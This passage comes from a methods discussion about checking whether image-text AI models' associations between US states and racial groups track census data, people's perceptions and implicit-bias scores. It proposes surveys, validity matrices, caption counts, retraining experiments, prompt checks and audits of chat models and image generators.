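Ratliff and Smith defend the test's validity on the grounds that IAT scores are related to other measures of people's evaluations and differ between groups in sensible ways. For example, 62 percent of heterosexual test takers lean toward straight people, compared with 27 percent of gay, lesbian and bisexual ones. Individual scores are imprecise, but giving people the same test several times may fix this, as Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai argue in *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias can be Measured Reliably*. If a single test has a reliability of 0.50, the average of four should have a reliability of 0.80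 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

Ratliff and Smith also see advantages in the psychologist Jan De Houwer's proposal to treat an IAT score as an example of biased behavior, without assuming that a hidden attitude underlies it. This avoids much of the argument over what the test reveals about people's minds. A state's average would then measure how much more easily its test takers pair good words with White faces than with Black faces, and researchers would still have to find out why that differs between Mississippi and Vermont.

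## How to design a better validation

Researchers could survey people about which racial group they picture when they think of a state such as Mississippi, since neither the census nor the race IAT measures this. They could then compare the answers with the image shares, census shares and bias scores to test whether the models follow a state's reputation where it differs from its population.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

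Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a measure needs two kinds of support. Convergent validity means it agrees with other measures of the same thing, preferably ones that use very different methods. Discriminant validity means it doesn't agree too closely with measures of other things. They cited a social intelligence test whose parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but at 0.29 to 0.48 with a general ability test, so the test didn't seem to measure anything distinct.

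A multitrait-multimethod matrix shows all the correlations between at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. For the states, the two traits could be the presence of Black residents and the presence of Latina/o residents, and the methods could be a model's ranking, the census and a survey. The table arranges CLIP's published results this way, with White test takers' bias scores as an extra row. Bold marks the cells where two methods measure the same group, and question marks show correlations that Wolfe and Caliskan didn't report.

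| | Black image share | Latina/o image share | Black census share | Latina/o census share | Black survey share | Latina/o survey share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latina/o image share | ? | | | | | |
| Black census share | **0.90** | ? | | | | |
| Latina/o census share | ? | **0.81** | ? | | | |
| Black survey share | **?** | ? | **?** | ? | | |
| Latina/o survey share | ? | **?** | ? | **?** | ? | |
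| State bias score | 0.64 | ? | 0.60 | ? | ? | ? |

Only four of the 21 cells have a number. Campbell and Fiske warn that isolated correlations tend to hide a measure's weaknesses, and they give four criteria for a full matrix:

- The bold correlations should be clearly above zero and reasonably large.
- They should be higher than correlations that share neither group nor method. For example, Black image shares should follow Black census shares more closely than Latina/o ones.
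- They should be higher than correlations between different groups measured by the same method.
- The groups should be related to each other in the same way whichever method measures them.

The ranking method will probably fail the last of these. Black and Latina/o faces have to share the same 108 places, which lowers the correlation between their image shares even if their census shares are unrelated. Campbell and Fiske call this distortion method variance. Researchers could reduce it by using each group's average cosine similarity to the state's name, because one group's average can rise without lowering another's.

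A matrix can rule out only the alternatives it includes. Poverty and climate also vary with the bias scores, so the matrix should include both. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026) reports that more elaborate statistical versions often fail to produce a stable solution and that researchers disagree about how to specify them. With only 51 places, comparing the plain correlations is safer.

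The bottom row would test Wolfe and Caliskan's explanation directly. If a state's reputation strengthens its White residents' bias, survey shares should correlate with bias scores after controlling for all four census shares. If image shares are a good measure of reputation, adding them to the survey shares should then do little to improve predictions of the bias scores. If image shares still predicted the scores after also controlling for survey shares, they would have to contain some other information, such as traces of the state's history.

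### Asking people whom they picture

In *Racialized Perceptions of Cities and the Attitudes of White Americans* (2026), Lindsay and Melcher ran a similar survey about cities. They recruited 750 White Americans and asked each to estimate the racial makeup of four of six large cities, using sliders from 0 to 100 percent. On average, respondents put the Black share at 22.1 percent in Seattle, where it is 6 percent, and at 44.5 percent in New Orleans, where it is 55 percent. They ranked the two cities correctly but greatly underestimated the difference between them.

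The 16 extra points for Seattle aren't necessarily a stereotype. As Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, point out, people overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones on almost any subject, including the share of dots on a screen that are black. On their account, people think in terms of odds and, because they are unsure, move their estimate toward a typical value:

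estimate = δ^(1−γ) × p^γ / [δ^(1−γ) × p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

Here p is the true share, δ is the odds of a typical proportion, and γ is the weight that people give to what they know about the group. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the typical proportion is 50 percent, so δ is 1. A group that makes up 10 percent of the population has odds of 1 to 9. The formula takes the square root of those odds, which gives 1 to 3, or an estimate of 25 percent. For a group that makes up 90 percent, the estimate is 75 percent.

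Landy and colleagues fitted this curve to a poll of 11,527 people in 14 countries. The answers typically differed from the true figures by 17 percentage points, but from the curve's predictions by only 6. The estimated share of immigrants was too high in all 14 countries, yet most of these estimates were lower than the curve predicted.

A survey of states should therefore measure a state's reputation by how far people's estimate falls above or below the curve. If two states are both 30 percent Black, the curve in the example predicts an estimate of about 40 percent for each. If people estimate 48 percent for one and 34 percent for the other, only the first has a reputation as a Black state, even though both estimates are above the true 30 percent.

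Researchers still dispute what causes the general distortion. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues applied the same account to Americans' estimates of racial and religious groups (*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, 2025). Kardosh and Sklar replied that minorities also stand out in perception and memory, so people overcount them before they answer any survey (*The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, 2026). Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues had already noted that people also overestimate how many blue marbles there are when a few are mixed with red ones (*No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, 2022). The dispute matters less for comparing states, as long as the distortion is about the same in states with the same true share.

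Residents and outsiders need separate averages because they seem to rely on different information. Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, asked 866 people to estimate the share of people of color in their neighborhood, city, state and country. White respondents who had people of color in their social circle were more likely to overestimate the local shares. Overestimation of the national share was more closely associated with how much news coverage of people of color they reported seeing. The stereotype view is about what outsiders picture, so outsiders' estimates are the ones to compare with the models.

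The survey should also have respondents rate how rural each state seems to them. *Local color*, a study in which US residents judged 70 locations, found that both White and Black respondents thought more rural places had larger White and smaller Black populations, even after allowing for real differences in racial makeup. Mississippi is a useful case because it is fairly rural but has a large Black population, including in the farming counties of the Delta. A model that had learned the rural stereotype might return fewer Black faces for a small Delta town than for a city with the same Black share.

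Sliders measure people's beliefs about numbers, which may differ from the image that first comes to mind. A second version of the survey could copy the models' task by showing four portraits, one from each group, and asking which person is most likely to live in Mississippi. Forced choices can exaggerate small differences, so it would matter more that the two versions agree on which states stand out than that they agree on percentages. About 500 people judging ten states each would provide roughly 100 answers per state. If individual slider estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, each state's average would have a standard error of about 2 points.

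### Where the three views make different predictions

Most states will be little help in separating the views, because their reputations roughly match their populations. The useful ones are those whose populations have changed quickly or whose reputations may be out of date:

| Case | Population view | Stereotype view | Caption view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, about 10 percent Latina/o in 1990 and 29 percent in 2019 | The image share fits the population when the pictures were taken | The image share is too low if people still picture the older Nevada | The image share depends on who appears in pictures captioned "Nevada", many of them from Las Vegas |
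| The District of Columbia, 71 percent Black in 1970 and 46 percent in 2019 | The Black image share is somewhat higher than Mississippi's | It is much higher, if the city's reputation dates from the 1970s | It could be lower, because many captions accompany pictures of politicians and tourists |
| New Mexico, 49 percent Latina/o, and California, 39 percent | New Mexico has the higher Latina/o image share | The state that people picture as more Latina/o has the higher share | The state whose captioned pictures show more Latina/o people has the higher share |

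These predictions are about how the places rank, because image shares don't estimate percentages. The entries for the stereotype view are guesses until a survey shows what people picture. Researchers should publish their predictions before they run the models. No single case would settle the question. New Mexico, for example, could rank too low just because a model can't reliably recognize Latina/o faces.

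Including groups other than Black and White people also makes it harder for one regional pattern to explain all the results. The South's history could explain why Black image shares, Black census shares and bias scores are correlated, but it wouldn't explain why a model returned too many Asian faces for one western state and too few for another.

### Counting pictures and retraining models

The stereotype and caption views are difficult to separate because a model can learn a state's reputation only from its training data. If researchers held the makeup of the captioned pictures constant, they would also remove the effect of any stereotype that had influenced the choice of pictures. They therefore need to find out first whether the makeup of the pictures explains the image shares, and then what led to that makeup.

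SLIP suits this best of the three models because it was trained on a public Flickr collection. Researchers could search the captions for state names, discard those that refer to other places, and classify the faces in the remaining pictures by apparent race, with people checking a sample. This would give a caption share for each state, which should predict SLIP's image shares better than the census does if the caption view is right. The survey can then help explain the caption shares. If, among states with similar populations, the ones people picture as Black states have higher Black caption shares, that would support the stereotype view. If the number of sports or historical pictures predicts the caption shares better, the selection probably has another cause.

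Many of the Flickr pictures have coordinates, so researchers could find pictures taken in Mississippi even when the captions don't name it. They could then compare everyone photographed in the state with the census to see who gets photographed, and with the people in pictures captioned "Mississippi" to see when people mention the state.

Retraining a model on altered data could show whether the pictures cause the model's associations, whereas counting pictures can show only a correlation. A set of 15 million image-text pairs is small enough to do this repeatedly. One experiment would select pictures so that the faces captioned with each state's name exactly matched the state's racial makeup. If the model's image shares still predicted bias scores beyond what the census explains, the extra information would have to come from elsewhere in the data. For example, captions about blues music might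 link Mississippi with Black musicians even when the picture shows only a guitar.

Another version would swap "Ohio" and "Mississippi" only in captions of pictures that show people. If the association with Black faces moved to "Ohio", the model must have learned it mainly from the people pictured. If it stayed with "Mississippi", scenery, objects and the surrounding words would be the more likely source. Both versions need several training runs, because models trained on the same data can differ by chance. They also need control runs in which researchers change the same number of captions at random.

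### Checking prompts, names and faces

A small change of wording can reverse a result. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) tested whether a version of CLIP associated White or Black faces more with pleasant words. The effect size was 1.05 in favor of White faces with the words alone, but 1.20 in favor of Black faces when "a picture that brings to mind" was put before each word. The average similarities behind these figures differed by only one or two hundredths, and both groups were closer to the unpleasant words with either wording. A study of states should therefore use perhaps ten wordings, chosen in advance, and report the range of correlations as well as the average.

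Wolfe and Caliskan give their prompt both with and without the words "the state of". The wording could make a considerable difference for Georgia, Washington and New York, whose names also refer to other places. Researchers should run both versions and then repeat the analysis without those three states.

Features of the faces that are unrelated to the state can also affect the result. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) varied race, gender, age, expression, lighting and pose separately across 18,000 artificial faces. Smiling changed CLIP's social judgments more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Even for a neutral phrase such as "a photo of a person", Asian women's faces were more similar to the text than other groups' faces were, and Black men's were less similar.

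Hausladen and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting each face's similarity to the neutral phrase. For the states, the natural baseline is "a photo of someone who lives in the United States". Suppose face A has a similarity of 0.26 to the phrase about Ohio and 0.27 to the baseline, while face B has 0.24 and 0.23. The original method ranks A higher. After subtraction, A scores −0.01 and B scores 0.01. B now ranks higher because only B is more similar to the Ohio phrase than to the baseline.

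A second set of faces would show whether the results depend on who volunteered for the Chicago Face Database. The artificial faces are well controlled but include only Asian, Black and White people. FairFace also includes Latina/o people, but many of its pictures come from the same Flickr collection as SLIP's training data, so researchers would have to remove any that SLIP was trained on.

### Pools, percentages and the number of places

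The validation should replace the balanced pool of portraits with one that matches the national population, and use the same mix for every state. Every hundred portraits would include about 60 White, 18 Latina/o, 13 Black and 6 Asian faces. A random ranking would then return roughly the same shares everywhere, and a model could do better only if its rankings reflected how the states differ. If each state's pool matched that state's own population, a model that ranked faces at random would look perfectly accurate.

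Researchers could also weight every portrait using the exponential in CLIP's training formula, instead of counting the portraits above a cutoff. In the ideal case for Mississippi, each portrait's weight would be its group's share of the state population divided by its share of the national population, or about 2.9 for Black portraits and 0.93 for White ones. The 13 Black portraits would then count as about 38 and the 60 White ones as about 56, matching the state's actual percentages. Real training pictures come from all over the world, so the estimates would be less accurate than this, but their errors would at least be in percentage points.

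For each model, the report of results should include:

- the average error in percentage points, and the slope and intercept of the fitted line, as well as r;
- rank correlations, and correlations with census shares on a logarithmic scale;
- all of these with and without the District of Columbia;
- the figures for each state, so that others can repeat the analysis.

These changes would still leave only 51 places to compare. If the true correlations were the ones in the 2022 paper, Williams's test would need about 300 places to have an 80 percent chance of detecting BLIP's lead of 0.09 over the census, and about 580 to detect CLIP's lead of 0.04. Cities would provide more places, and Hehman and colleagues have already analyzed bias in 338 urban areas. But city names are often ambiguous, and city bias scores are less reliable than state ones. By the Spearman–Brown formula, eight years of tests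 would give White test takers' averages a reliability of about 0.62 for urban areas, compared with 0.95 for states.

### Chat models and image generators

Many current models answer in text, so they don't provide a similarity score for every face. Asking BLIP "What state does this person live in?" was an early way of testing a model through its text answers. A chat model may decline to guess where someone lives from a photograph, and how researchers score refusals can determine the result.

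In *VISBIAS*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed five models 700 photographs and asked multiple-choice questions about each person's income, education, politics and religion. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer, which the study scored as unbiased. Yet the same models used noticeably different words for different groups when they described the photographs. Those models are now old, but counting refusals as unbiased is still a problem because it would hide the difference if a model declined to guess for Black faces but answered for White ones. A better validation would report refusal rates separately, broken down by state and racial group.

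Indirect tasks produce fewer gaps in the data. Huang and colleagues asked models to complete a form with 20 personal details, five of which they had filled in at random. They rotated the order because earlier answers can influence later ones. For the states, researchers could fill in only the place of residence and ask for a fictional person's name, age, job, race and hobbies. After several hundred forms per state, they could compare the racial shares with the census and the survey.

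They should also ask the model directly what percentage of Mississippi's residents are Black, with web search turned off. A current model was probably trained on the census figures. If it gives the correct percentage but makes 70 percent of its fictional Mississippians Black, a lack of information about the population can't explain the error. Image-text models can't provide this comparison because they don't answer questions about numbers.

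Safety training can make either explanation harder to test. Developers may train a model to produce a more varied mix of people, which could make each racial group's share more similar across states and weaken correlations that were strong in the original data. When developers publish the model from both before and after this training, researchers can run the same test on each version. If only the final model gives similar shares for every state, the safety training is the likely reason.

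For image generators, Mucher and colleagues' audit of 50 places provides most of the procedure. A state-level version would need more than the audit's 100 pictures per prompt, because a share of 30 percent would have a standard error of 4.6 points with 100 pictures, compared with 1.4 points with 1,000. Some products also use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before generating a picture, and the rewritten prompt may mention race. Researchers should save the rewritten prompt where they can, or use a generator they can run themselves. Otherwise, they might attribute an association to the image model when it came from the rewriting.
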